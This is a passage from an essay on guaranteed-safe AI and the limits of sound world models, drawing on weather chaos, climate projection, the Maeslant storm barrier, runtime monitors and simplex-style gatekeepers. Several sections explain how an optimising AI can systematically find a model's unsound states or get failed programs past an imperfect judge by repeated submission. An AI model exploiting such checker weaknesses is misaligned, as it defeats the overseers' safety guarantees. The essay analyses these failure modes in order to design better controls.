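The list forbids nearly every sequence, because there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of 300 letters and no board will ever consider more than a tiny fraction of them. This would hardly affect a factory that makes the same vaccine every day, but a laboratory using AI to design new proteins would have to wait for approval of every design.

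The board can decide what to approve using evidence that would never support a proof, such as animal studies, experience with similar proteins and the predictions of an imperfect model. It can also remove a sequence from the list when new evidence turns up.

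## What changes when weather and climate are part of the system?

Operators of dams, flood barriers and power grids can't control the weather the way a biosafety board can control which DNA sequences a machine may make. They can only forecast it, estimate its limits or build for the worst. Physicists know the equations of the atmosphere well, but meteorologists have good reason to think that no amount of data will let them predict a particular storm many months ahead. Climate projections avoid that difficulty because they don't depend on predicting particular storms, but they have other problems.

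### Two results by Edward Lorenz

Lorenz's 1963 paper, *Deterministic nonperiodic flow*, introduced the three-variable system with the butterfly-shaped attractor, in which tiny errors in the starting state ruin a long forecast. But those errors grow exponentially at a fixed average rate, so each tenfold reduction in the starting error extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

Lorenz's second result, from 1969, is much more pessimistic. Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that Lorenz had this result in mind when he asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. The atmosphere has motions of many sizes, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in single clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies beneath the clouds double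 sooner still. An error that starts in the smallest eddies soon becomes as large as those eddies allow. By then it has disturbed slightly larger ones, and it keeps spreading to larger motions until it reaches whole weather systems.

Suppose a model can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of its grid boxes lets it represent smaller motions, but in Palmer's example errors in those motions grow twice as fast, so the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. However often the modellers repeat this, the total never exceeds

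7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Lorenz calculated that motions the size of a cumulus cloud can be predicted at most about an hour ahead, weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest motions a few weeks ahead.

The sum is finite only because the steps get shorter quickly enough, as *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) explains. An eddy of width ℓ and speed *u* takes about ℓ/*u* to disturb its surroundings. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, *u* is proportional to ℓ^(1/3), so each halving of ℓ multiplies this time by 0.63, and all the steps together take about 2.7 times as long as the largest one. If *u* were proportional to ℓ, every step would take the same time and there would be no finite limit. The atmosphere is closer to this second case at scales of thousands of kilometres and to the first below a few hundred, which is one reason meteorologists disagree about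 where the limit lies.

In an idealised fluid with almost no friction, even the random motion of molecules can set off the process, according to *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026). Real air has some friction, so the limit isn't strictly absolute. Once the starting error is smaller than the smallest eddies, which turn over in roughly a tenth of a second, errors grow at a fixed rate again, but another tenfold improvement in the data then adds perhaps only a few seconds to the forecast.

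Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite forecast limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, and linked the question to the Millennium Prize problem about them. OpenAI's proof has since settled the prize problem, but it doesn't establish a forecast limit for the atmosphere. That would require a proof about the flows that occur there.

When a verifier starts from realistic data, the set of states the atmosphere could reach soon includes nearly every weather pattern the season allows. A proof about next month's water level has to cover all of those patterns.

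### Have learned weather models broken the limit?

Neural networks trained on about forty years of past weather now match or beat physics-based models on many measures. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether one of them, Pangu-Weather, reproduces the rapid early growth of very small errors that Lorenz described in 1969. They compared pairs of forecasts whose starting states differed by a thousandth of the typical uncertainty. The difference grew very fast at first in a physics-based model, but not in Pangu-Weather. Palmer took this as a warning that such models lack some of the relevant physics.

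Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, considered the opposite possibility, that the learned models are right and the two-week limit is wrong. They used GraphCast, a neural network that lets a computer calculate how any small change in the starting state would alter the forecast. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average. In 61 forecasts optimised over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

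This method requires knowing the weather in advance, so forecasters can't use it. It's also unclear whether the adjustments bring the starting state closer to the real atmosphere or cancel out GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather can't use all the adjusted data, but much of the improvement seems to be specific to GraphCast.

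In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each period. This reduced the error about as much as adjusting the starting state had, and so did various mixtures of the two. A good fit to past weather therefore can't show whether the error came from the data or the model. Using a second model helps somewhat, because when they accepted only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the difference between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 percent to 10 percent.

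In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed that learned models are accurate and lack the butterfly effect for the same reason. In their explanation, the training data are too coarse to include small, fast motions, so the networks learn the average influence of those motions without their rapid error growth. They tested this in a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks trained on all the variables at short intervals. But only the networks trained on the full data reproduced anything like the butterfly effect.

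Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version that advances in 24-hour steps stays skilful for 9.3 days. The version that advances in one-hour steps shows much more realistic error growth but stays skilful for only 2 days. It also feeds its own errors back into itself 24 times as often, which may account for part of the loss. Newer models generate many possible forecasts instead of one. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four of these models for a single starting date. They found that errors spread to larger scales as they should, but that the models reproduced the fast initial growth of small errors poorly.

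A forecaster may accept a model in which errors grow too slowly if its forecasts are more accurate. Such a model is dangerous for verification because it gives a reachable set that is too small, so it can be unsound even if it forecasts better than its rivals.

Rare events are a further difficulty, since safety specifications are mostly about them. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* reports that neural networks could not forecast events beyond the range of their training data, and Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* describes a study in which physics-based models did better on extremes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the networks can still learn about a kind of storm that is new to one region from similar storms elsewhere.

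How far ahead weather can be predicted is still unsettled. Vonich and Hakim review experiments with physics-based models that suggest a limit of about 15 to 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Physics World reports a much higher estimate of around 129 days. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales. If so, better observations would still help. But even the highest of these estimates, about four months, is far shorter than the century a dam has to last.

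### Predicting averages instead of storms

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first describes how the climate will develop over time, such as whether next winter will be colder than usual. The second describes how the statistics of the weather would change under different conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. The second kind doesn't depend on the order in which weather events occur, so it can succeed long after a weather forecast has failed. Similarly, the long-run statistics of the one-line chaotic model *x*(next) = 4*x*(1 − *x*) are predictable even though its values many steps ahead aren't.

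Conservation of energy makes the global average temperature especially suitable for this. If the Earth absorbs more energy than it gives off, it warms until the two balance again. The long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, called the climate sensitivity, is approximately

Δ*T* = *F* / (3.2 − *f*).

Here *F* is the extra energy that the doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 3.9 watts per square metre. The planet would radiate 3.2 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming if nothing else changed, and *f* is how much other changes reduce that response. With *f* = 0, the warming is 1.2 degrees. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting snow and ice expose darker ground. Together these add about 1.6 to *f*, which doubles the warming to 2.4 degrees.

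Clouds are the largest remaining uncertainty. Low clouds mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin ones mostly warm it by trapping heat, and warming changes both. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated in 2021 that clouds add about 0.4 to *f*, with a range of roughly −0.1 to 0.9. The formula gives 3.3 degrees for the central estimate, 2.3 for the low end and 5.6 for the high end. The temperature range extends further above the central estimate than below it because *f* is in the denominator.

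Climate models represent most clouds with closures because simulating them directly would take too much computing. Many clouds are a few hundred metres across, whereas the grid boxes of a typical climate model are about 100 kilometres wide. Lorenz estimated that doubling the width of the boxes might make a model ten times faster. At that rate, shrinking them from 100 kilometres to 100 metres, which takes ten halvings, would need ten billion times as much computing.

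Lorenz warned that a closure can fit the available data well and fail outside them. His example was a rule relating a region's temperature to how much sunlight it reflects. The rule was based only on measurements from a warm period between ice ages, so nobody could be sure it would hold in an ice age. The same uncertainty applies to a climate several degrees warmer than today's.

A closure can also make a model understate the uncertainty in its predictions. *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence* (2026) tested closures in a simplified model of turbulence. Those that always give the same output for the same input produced too narrow a range of outcomes, while those with a random component reproduced the actual growth of uncertainty. According to Palmer, most weather models now include some randomness, but many climate models still don't.

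The IPCC combined climate models with the warming since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates, and concluded that climate sensitivity is probably between 2.5 and 4 degrees and very probably between 2 and 5. James Hansen and colleagues have since argued for about 4.5 degrees. A verifier could use the wider range, but "very probably" means that experts judge the chance to be at least 90 percent, which leaves up to a 10 percent chance that the range is wrong. A long guarantee needs error rates of around one in a million.

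### Why nobody can date a tipping point

Lorenz also considered systems that can stay in one climate for a long time and then switch to another, perhaps as the Earth does between ice ages and warm periods. Climate scientists now worry that warming could push parts of the Earth past a tipping point, after which a large change continues by itself and is hard to reverse. One candidate is the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north and helps keep northern Europe mild.

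In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from past sea temperatures that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095. Their method relies on some systems recovering more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In the simplest case, if the pressure on the system rises steadily, the square of its recovery rate falls in a straight line, which researchers can extend to zero to estimate the date of collapse.

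Suppose the recovery rate was 1.0 per year in 1900 and 0.8 in 2000. Its square fell from 1 to 0.64 in a century, and at that pace it would reach zero in about 2178. If the rate in 2000 was really 0.9, the date becomes 2426, and if it was 0.7, the date becomes 2096. An error of 0.1 in the 2000 measurement therefore moves the date by decades or centuries.

Instruments have monitored the Atlantic circulation continuously only since 2004, so researchers infer its earlier strength from sea temperatures. Ships recorded these sparsely, and scientists later filled the gaps using statistical methods. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues recalculated when the circulation might tip, using different temperature records and different ways of inferring the circulation from them. The estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that historical data can't support a prediction of when major parts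 of the climate system will tip.

More data wouldn't remove every problem. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) points out that such studies assume a particular kind of tipping, in which the original state gradually loses its stability. A large random disturbance, or a change in conditions too fast for the system to follow, can also push a system into a different state while the original one is still stable. Slower recovery may give no useful warning in either case. It's also unclear whether the collapses in some ocean simulations are true switches between two stable states or long-lasting but temporary responses. A cautious modeller can allow for both a working and a collapsed circulation, but then has to plan for two very different European climates.

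### Can a nearly correct model give useless probabilities?

Probabilities are the usual answer to uncertain forecasts, and forecasters generate them by running a model from many slightly different starting states. In 2014 the philosophers Roman Frigg and Seamus Bradley and the mathematicians Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argued that this can fail badly if the model itself is slightly wrong. They imagined fish in a pond whose population, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows an equation very close to the one that forecasters use:

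Model: *x*(next) = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

Fish: *x*(next) = 3.92*x*(1 − *x*) + 0.32[*x*(1 − *x*)]²

Starting from the same population, the two equations give results that differ by at most 0.005 after one step. Suppose the forecasters know only that the population starts somewhere between 0.2999 and 0.3001. After eight steps, every run of the model gives a value between about 0.42 and 0.48, but the real population lies between about 0.32 and 0.37. The forecasters have allowed for the error in their data and still assign zero probability to every value the real population could have. More runs of the same model won't help, because the error is in the model's equation.

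Frigg and colleagues concluded that nobody should base decisions on a nonlinear model's probabilities without a reason to think its structural errors are harmless. Frigg, Smith and the physicist David Stainforth applied this conclusion to official British projections from 2009, which gave probabilities for climate changes in 25-kilometre squares as far ahead as the 2080s.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg replied, first with William Goodwin and later with Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas. They accepted that a small change to an equation can sometimes transform a system's behaviour, but denied that this makes fast and severe failure typical. They also argued that the fish are a poor analogy for climate projection. Climate scientists don't try to predict a particular sequence of states, and they check a model's output against other evidence before they turn it into probabilities.

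The fish equations partly support this reply. In the long run, the model is above 0.9 for 20.5 percent of the time and the fish population for about 20.3 percent, so this error hardly changes the statistics. But other errors of about the same size do change them. If the fish follow the model with 3.96027 in place of 4, the one-step error is still at most 0.01, yet almost every starting population settles into a cycle of four values: 0.50, 0.99, 0.04 and 0.15. The population is then never between 0.6 and 0.9, where the model spends 23 percent of its time.

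Winsberg and colleagues are right that a structural error needn't ruin a projection, but Frigg and colleagues are right that someone has to show it doesn't. The case that a projection survives such errors is strongest for global average temperature, because conservation of energy constrains it and there is evidence from past climates. The case is much weaker for the heaviest day of rain in one river valley in 2080, which is closer to what the designer of a dam or flood barrier needs to know.

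### The barrier that decides for itself

The Maeslant storm surge barrier protects Rotterdam from the North Sea, and its engineers used formal methods on its control software. Two hollow doors, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, rest in docks on either side of a shipping channel. To close the barrier, the system floods the docks, floats the doors into the channel and fills them with water until they sink to the bottom.

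A computer system called BOS decides when to do this, using weather forecasts, water measurements and flood simulations. Its designers estimated that people fail about once in a thousand times at such complex tasks, which wasn't good enough. According to Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999), in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods*, the probability that BOS fails to close the barrier when necessary had to be below 1 in 10,000, and the probability that it fails to reopen the barrier on request below 1 in 100,000. Failing to reopen is more dangerous because water from the Rhine could build up behind the doors and destroy the barrier. (A later account, Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, gives 1 in 100,000 for both.)

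The developers wrote 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of program code. A tool called Spin checked their design for communication between the system's processes for deadlocks, in which processes wait for each other forever, and livelocks, in which they stay busy without making progress. This uncovered significant errors early. For most other parts, the formal specification mainly served as a precise description for programmers and testers, and software checked only its grammar and data types. The developers didn't fully prove any line of the program correct. Ken Madlener and colleagues later examined the code that determines whether a water level is excessive, and found discrepancies between it and its specification.

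The rules for when and how to close the barrier stayed in ordinary prose. Goorden and colleagues later formalised part of them, using 19 models of components and 95 requirements. A program then built a controller from these in a few seconds that satisfies every requirement in the model. The hardest part was finding out what the rules were for. In one draft, the controller could raise the water in the docks only after the harbour's control centre had confirmed a message. The barrier's experts explained that if no confirmation arrives, BOS should issue a warning and carry on. Under the draft rule, a controller proven to satisfy every requirement could still have waited for a reply while the sea rose.

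In *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software*, Visscher modelled the software that moves the barrier's arms and checked 17 properties, including how the software responds to certain sensor faults. Visscher had to leave out a few situations because they produced too many states to check.

None of these proofs covers the storm itself. The model by Goorden and colleagues represents an approaching flood as a series of events, such as the moment when BOS should issue a warning or start to close. The proof shows that the controller responds correctly to those events, but whether they occur early enough depends on the forecast, which the model takes as given.

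The proofs also leave out most of the machinery. Dutch engineers designed the barrier as a whole to fail at most once in 1,000 closures. In the mid-2000s, reviews of its equipment, software and procedures put the figure closer to 1 in 10. After extensive improvements, the estimate fell to about 1 in 100, which the Dutch government accepted as the new standard. If BOS meets its own target of 1 in 10,000, it accounts for only about 1 percent of the remaining risk, and replacing it with perfect software would reduce the total only to about 1 in 101.

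These estimates come from analysing how parts can fail, because the barrier closes too rarely for anyone to measure its reliability directly. Operators test it once a year, and storms had closed it only three times by the end of 2023. Confirming a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 closures without a failure, which would take more than two centuries at this pace. Sea-level rise will make the barrier close more often, which will provide more evidence. But if it has to close every year instead of every ten years, the same failure rate will cause ten times as many failures.

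The barrier also has no position that is always safe. A water tower's backup controller can open or close a valve according to the level, but closing the barrier by default can flood Rotterdam from the river side, and leaving it open by default can let in the sea. If the barrier should close at 3 metres and the forecast is 2.8 metres, give or take 0.3, a cautious system closes it because the water could exceed the threshold. But doing this every time would block one of the world's busiest ports for many storms that turn out to be harmless.

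### What operators can still prove

The barrier needs a forecast for only a day or so, well within the limits that Lorenz described. Short horizons also help with reservoirs. Suppose the water in a reservoir with a surface of 10 square kilometres is 3 metres below the top of the dam, and the outlets can release 500 cubic metres per second. If rain gauges, upstream measurements and a cautious forecast put an upper bound of 600 cubic metres per second on the inflow for three days, the level rises by at most 0.86 metres per day, or 2.6 metres over the three days. This proves that the dam won't overflow in that time, as long as the inflow stays within that bound and the outlets work.

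To guarantee safety for a whole winter, the operators would have to plan for the largest plausible flood instead of the forecast one. If that flood brings 1,500 cubic metres per second for a day, they need to keep 8.6 metres of empty space all season, and farmers and towns lose that water if the flood never comes. Renewing a short guarantee every day wastes much less water. Lake Mendocino in California, where operators now use forecasts of heavy rain to decide how much water to keep, held about a fifth more at the end of the winter of 2020 than the old rules would have allowed.

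Even the largest plausible flood depends on the climate. Engineers estimate it partly from how much moisture the air can hold, which rises by about 7 percent for each degree Celsius of warming. An estimate based on twentieth-century weather may therefore be too low.

Some limits on grids that rely on wind and sunshine are far more certain. Astronomers can calculate the Sun's position for any minute of the coming century, which gives a firm upper limit on how much power a solar farm can produce. This is enough to prove that the farm's output won't overload the power line that carries it. But proving that a city will have enough power requires a lower limit on the farm's output, which is close to zero on a heavily overcast day.

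Wind power is harder to predict than wind speed because it grows with the cube of the speed, so a wind 10 percent stronger than forecast carries 33 percent more power. A model that covers every possibility has to include a calm across the whole region, and supply is then guaranteed only if storage and other power plants can meet the entire demand. To rely on less backup, operators need to know how likely long calms are, and for a grid that will run until 2060, those probabilities depend on regional climate projections.

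Engineers can calculate how high the water can rise before it flows over a dike, much as they can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength, but they can't prove how often the sea will reach that level. If the chance of that happening is 1 percent each year, the dike has a 39 percent chance of overflowing at least once in 50 years. If a changed climate raises the annual chance to 2 percent, the 50-year chance rises to 64 percent, even though the calculation of the dike's limit is still correct.

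## Can a deliberately cautious model replace an accurate one?

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI argue that modellers don't have to resolve the uncertainty in grids, factories, cells and weather if they can put a limit on it. A safety proof needs a sound model, which can be vague as long as it covers everything that could happen. The designer of a dike, for example, doesn't know how high the sea will rise in 2080, but can build to a level it almost certainly won't reach. The proposal to forbid every virus that can enter a human cell works the same way.

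One proponent illustrated the idea in 2025 with a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. That prediction can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature or the full starting state. The same proponent cited a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in simulation. Its builders found the soft rubber of the bat hard to simulate, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot still beat many human players. But as the proponent acknowledged, nobody has certified how large the error in that approximation can be. The robot is therefore evidence that a crude model can be useful, but not that it can be sound.

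### What caution costs

Suppose a motor balances a heavy load, and *x* is how far the load leans from upright. The further it leans, the faster it falls. The motor can push back, but gusts, friction and anything else the modeller doesn't understand also push on the load:

*x*′ = *ax* + *u* + *w*, with |*u*| ≤ *U* and |*w*| ≤ *W*.

Here *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes, *a* measures how unstable the load is, *u* is the motor's push, and *w* is the unknown disturbance.

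When the load leans to the right, the motor's best response is to push left with its full force, *U*. The worst disturbance pushes right with force *W*. The lean then changes at the rate *ax* − *U* + *W*, so it doesn't grow as long as

*x* ≤ (*U* − *W*)/*a*.

The same holds on the left. Beyond that lean, the worst disturbance wins even against the motor's full force, and nobody can guarantee anything. For *a* = 1 and *U* = 2, the limits are:

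| Assumed limit on the disturbance (*W*) | Largest lean with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 2.0 | 0 |

Every row can describe the same machine. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.5 but an unsure modeller sets the bound at 1.9, the guarantee covers only a fifteenth of the range it could have covered, and the gatekeeper rejects nearly every plan. With a bound of 2.0, the model is still sound, but the guarantee is vacuous.

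Guessing too low is worse. Suppose the modeller sets the disturbance limit at 0.5 when the true limit is 1.0. The gatekeeper then approves a plan that takes the load to a lean of 1.4. If the disturbance stays at its true limit, the lean after *t* seconds is 1 + 0.4e^*t*, even with the motor at full force. After three seconds it is about 9.

Caution also excludes a larger share of the safe combinations as the number of variables grows. Raising *W* from 0.5 to 1.0 removes a third of the safe range for one variable. In a system with ten separate variables of this kind, the same change leaves (2/3)^10 of the safe combinations, or 1.7 percent.

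Engineers can make caution less restrictive by using a stronger motor. With *U* = 4, even the pessimistic *W* of 1.9 allows a lean of 2.1. They can also avoid the instability by making *a* negative, so that the load returns to upright by itself, like a hanging lamp. A load that starts upright then never leans further than *W*/|*a*|, even with the motor off. Caution therefore restricts a system fairly little when it is naturally stable or has power to spare, but severely when it is unstable and operates near its limits.

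### A bet about a lock

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a popular tool for testing software, doubts that sound models of interesting systems can be useful. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality closely enough, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds later dismissed the idea that sound overapproximations could be feasible without being vacuous. Hatfield-Dodds also challenged proponents to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous outcomes without also blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies gene editing and biosecurity. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but turned down an offer to co-author the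 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

In *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) proposed a series of demonstrations, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A lock is a favourable case for formal modelling because it has few parts and engineers understand its mechanics well. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a compact test of the whole approach and predicted that either nobody would try or the attempt would fail. The disagreement led to a bet, with Goldhaber staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

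Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a lock design with a formal proof that it can't be mechanically picked, or if fewer than three matching copies exist. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If somebody makes the locks, experts can see the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an expert succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if every credible attempt fails. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each gives half of their stake to charity.

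Goldhaber later put the chance of winning below 10 percent but did not concede. Goldhaber had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and had seen none. At these odds, the break-even chance is one in eleven, or about 9 percent. The first deadline is the end of this month, and no qualifying lock seems to have appeared. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to build one, that will be evidence about funding and interest, but only weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible.

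Much of the difficulty lies in defining "picked". Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a lock that had no formal proof and was not part of the bet. Its key moves inside the mechanism before meeting the pins, and its maker had added a plastic pin to defeat a technique called impressioning. A hobbyist still opened it with that technique by inserting a blank brass key, turning it gently, filing the places where the pins had left marks, and repeating this for over an hour. Hackaday notes that some people would still call the lock unpickable because the attack took so long and required knowing the possible depths of the cuts.

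Steve Omohundro accepts that any security proof covers only a stated class of attackers. He suggests physically separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing an attacker can reach reveals the correct pattern. This change to the lock would make the proof easier without requiring a better model of everything an attacker might do.

### Where does the limit come from?

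Some excess caution comes from crude calculation, and better mathematics can remove it. In the discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, Omohundro gives the example of *x* − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. A simple verifier that treats the two *x*'s as unrelated calculates a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. But better mathematics can't remove the caution needed because nobody knows the value of *W*.

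Physics sometimes provides the maximum that a cautious model needs. For example, the size of an outlet pipe limits how fast a water tower can drain. Regulations are a less reliable source, since several Spanish power plants disconnected in conditions that the rules required them to withstand. When the mechanism is unknown, as with a protein whose function nobody has identified, modellers have no equation for calculating a maximum and have to rely on observation.

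In 2016 Hendrik Roehm, Matthias Althoff and colleagues described reachset conformance, a systematic way to compare a model with observations. An engineer records test runs of the real system and, for each run, computes the model's reachable set from the same starting state and inputs. The model conforms if these sets contain every measurement. If they don't, the engineer widens the range of disturbances the model allows until they do.

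For the balancing machine, rearranging the equation gives the disturbance at each recorded moment:

*w* = *x*′ − *ax* − *u*.

If the largest value in the records is 0.44 in either direction, then *W* must be at least 0.44. The engineer can also adjust *a* so that the equation explains as much of the motion as possible and *W* stays small. This helps avoid unnecessary caution and can show that a model is wrong, but the limit covers only what happened during the tests.

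Suppose the largest disturbance in each year is independent of other years and follows the same distribution. After *n* years of records, the chance that the next *m* years will bring a new maximum is

*m*/(*n* + *m*),

because the largest of all *n* + *m* values is equally likely to occur in any year. After ten years of records, the chance of a new maximum is about 9 percent in the next year and 50 percent in the next ten. Reducing the chance for a single year to 1 percent takes 99 years of records. An engineer can add a margin, for example by doubling the recorded maximum, but needs some further knowledge about the system to know whether doubling is enough.

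Real records are often less informative than this. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, points out that the most useful data about power networks and chemical plants would come from faults and extreme conditions, which careful operators avoid. The data also come from a system that already has a controller, so a model fitted to them may wrongly predict the effects of a new controller that acts differently. Before the 2016 California wildfire, years of ordinary records from the solar farms would probably have suggested a small *W*. They would not have shown that a briefly distorted voltage could shut down hundreds of megawatts of inverters.

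### Why optimisation makes model errors worse

Unlike ordinary noise, an AI that searches for the best plan may systematically find a model's mistakes, even if it isn't trying to do harm. Suppose an AI compares a million plans for running a chemical plant, and the model wrongly classifies ten dangerous ones as safe. A plan chosen at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of the ten. But precautions usually take time or money, so a plan that omits a necessary precaution may score higher than the safe ones. If the ten dangerous plans have the ten highest scores, the AI will choose one of them every time. Testers could correctly measure the error rate as 1 in 100,000 and still not know how dangerous the AI's choice would be.

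*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives the example of a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot discovers a rarely used shortcut, which its model predicts is safe because the training data contain no forklifts there. The paper proposes tracking how well the data cover each part of the model and refusing to certify routes with too little coverage. A related method, safe policy improvement, considers every plausible model that fits the data and accepts a new strategy only if it can certify an improvement under all of them. This gives protection, but it requires extensive data and so far works mainly on small problems.

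An AI's actions can also make an accurate model wrong. Ghosh describes simplified models of turbulence that engineers used to control the flow behind an obstacle. The models represented the flow as a combination of a few typical patterns, but those patterns changed once the controller began to act. Thompson's evolved circuit likewise used physical effects that its digital description left out.

If the checker makes mistakes, repeated attempts also make it more likely that a failed program will pass. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, review AI agents that write programs for robots, and argue that verification must be reliable enough to trust while an agent searches for programs that pass. They cite a test of thirteen AI systems that judge whether a robot has completed a task. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and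 on failures) of only 0.77. If a judge wrongly passes one failed program in five, and an agent submits ten failed programs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

A sound model covers every action within its range, however unusual, so an AI could search indefinitely without finding a dangerous plan that passes the model's check. This is a strong argument for preferring soundness to average accuracy when the controller is a powerful optimiser. But a model that is unsound in only a few states can still fail badly if the AI's search reaches one of them, so limits fitted to past data protect much less against such an AI than against ordinary noise.

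### Checking the model during operation

Runtime monitors can catch some model errors that no test found in advance. In 2014, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex, a rigorous way to build such monitors. It starts with a model that engineers have already proved safe and derives a formula that describes which changes in the sensor readings are possible under the model, along with a proof that the formula is correct. The monitor checks the formula after each step.

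In the water tower, the level can change from *x* to *y* in one step if

*y* = *x* + *u* − *d*, for some *d* between 0.1 and 0.4.

The monitor can't measure the draw, *d*, directly. Eliminating it gives a formula that contains only the two gauge readings and the valve setting:

*x* + *u* − 0.4 ≤ *y* ≤ *x* + *u* − 0.1.

If the gauge is accurate and every pair of readings satisfies the formula, the safety proof applies to what the real water level has done so far. The cracked main triggers an alarm because the first reading is 6.05 metres and the formula requires at least 6.1.

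Gauge errors make the crack harder to detect. If each reading can be off by 0.05 metres, the monitor has to allow an extra 0.1 metres in both directions, and a reading of 6.05 metres no longer triggers an alarm. Comparing readings several steps apart would probably still reveal the crack, but later. The monitor also checks only the quantities in the model, so it would give no warning that the tower's legs were rusting.

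ModelPlex can also check a controller's decision before it takes effect, and can check whether the system will stay safe until the next reading even if it departs somewhat from the model. But the second check requires a limit on the size of that departure, so the modeller again needs a trustworthy value of *W*.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed" if people take it to mean unconditional safety. The proof shows that the system is safe as long as the model holds, and a monitor is useful because the model may stop holding. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes a similar distinction for software. A proof can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification matches the world, so even verified programs need other layers of defence.

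### Time to react and a safe place to stop

A monitor can prevent harm only if a person or system can respond to its alarm. In a design called the simplex architecture, engineers prove in advance that a simple backup controller can keep the system safe if it starts from certain states. Before each action by the AI, the gatekeeper computes every state the action could lead to and checks that the backup could take over safely from all of them. If the check passes, the AI may act. If it fails, the backup takes over immediately, which is safe because the previous check passed. Engineers don't have to prove anything about how the AI chooses its actions, and each check covers only a step or two. A variant called black-box simplex doesn't need the advance proof either. Its gatekeeper checks a specific sequence of backup actions each time and, if the check fails, uses the last sequence that passed.

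The backup needs enough time, however. Suppose the balancing machine has *W* = 0.5, so the backup can recover from a lean of up to 1.5. Suppose also that switching to the backup takes τ seconds, during which the AI might push the wrong way with full force. The gatekeeper can then let the AI act only while the lean is at most

4e^(−τ) − 2.5.

An instant switch allows a lean of 1.5. A delay of 0.1 seconds reduces this to 1.1, and a delay of 0.25 seconds reduces it to 0.6. If the delay is longer than 0.47 seconds, the AI can't safely act. The Iberian grid lost synchronism within seconds of the largest trips, far too quickly for a human operator to intervene.

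A backup must also respond correctly to the problem that occurs, even if it isn't the one engineers planned for. In Spain, automatic schemes disconnected customers to make up for lost generation, as designed, but this made the actual problem worse by raising the voltage further.

The system must also have a state in which it can safely stay. An operator can stop an etching machine and lose only a few wafers, but a hospital can't wait safely without electricity, and nobody can reliably recall an organism that has spread in the wild. Rotterdam's storm barrier has the same problem, because neither its open nor its closed position is always safe.

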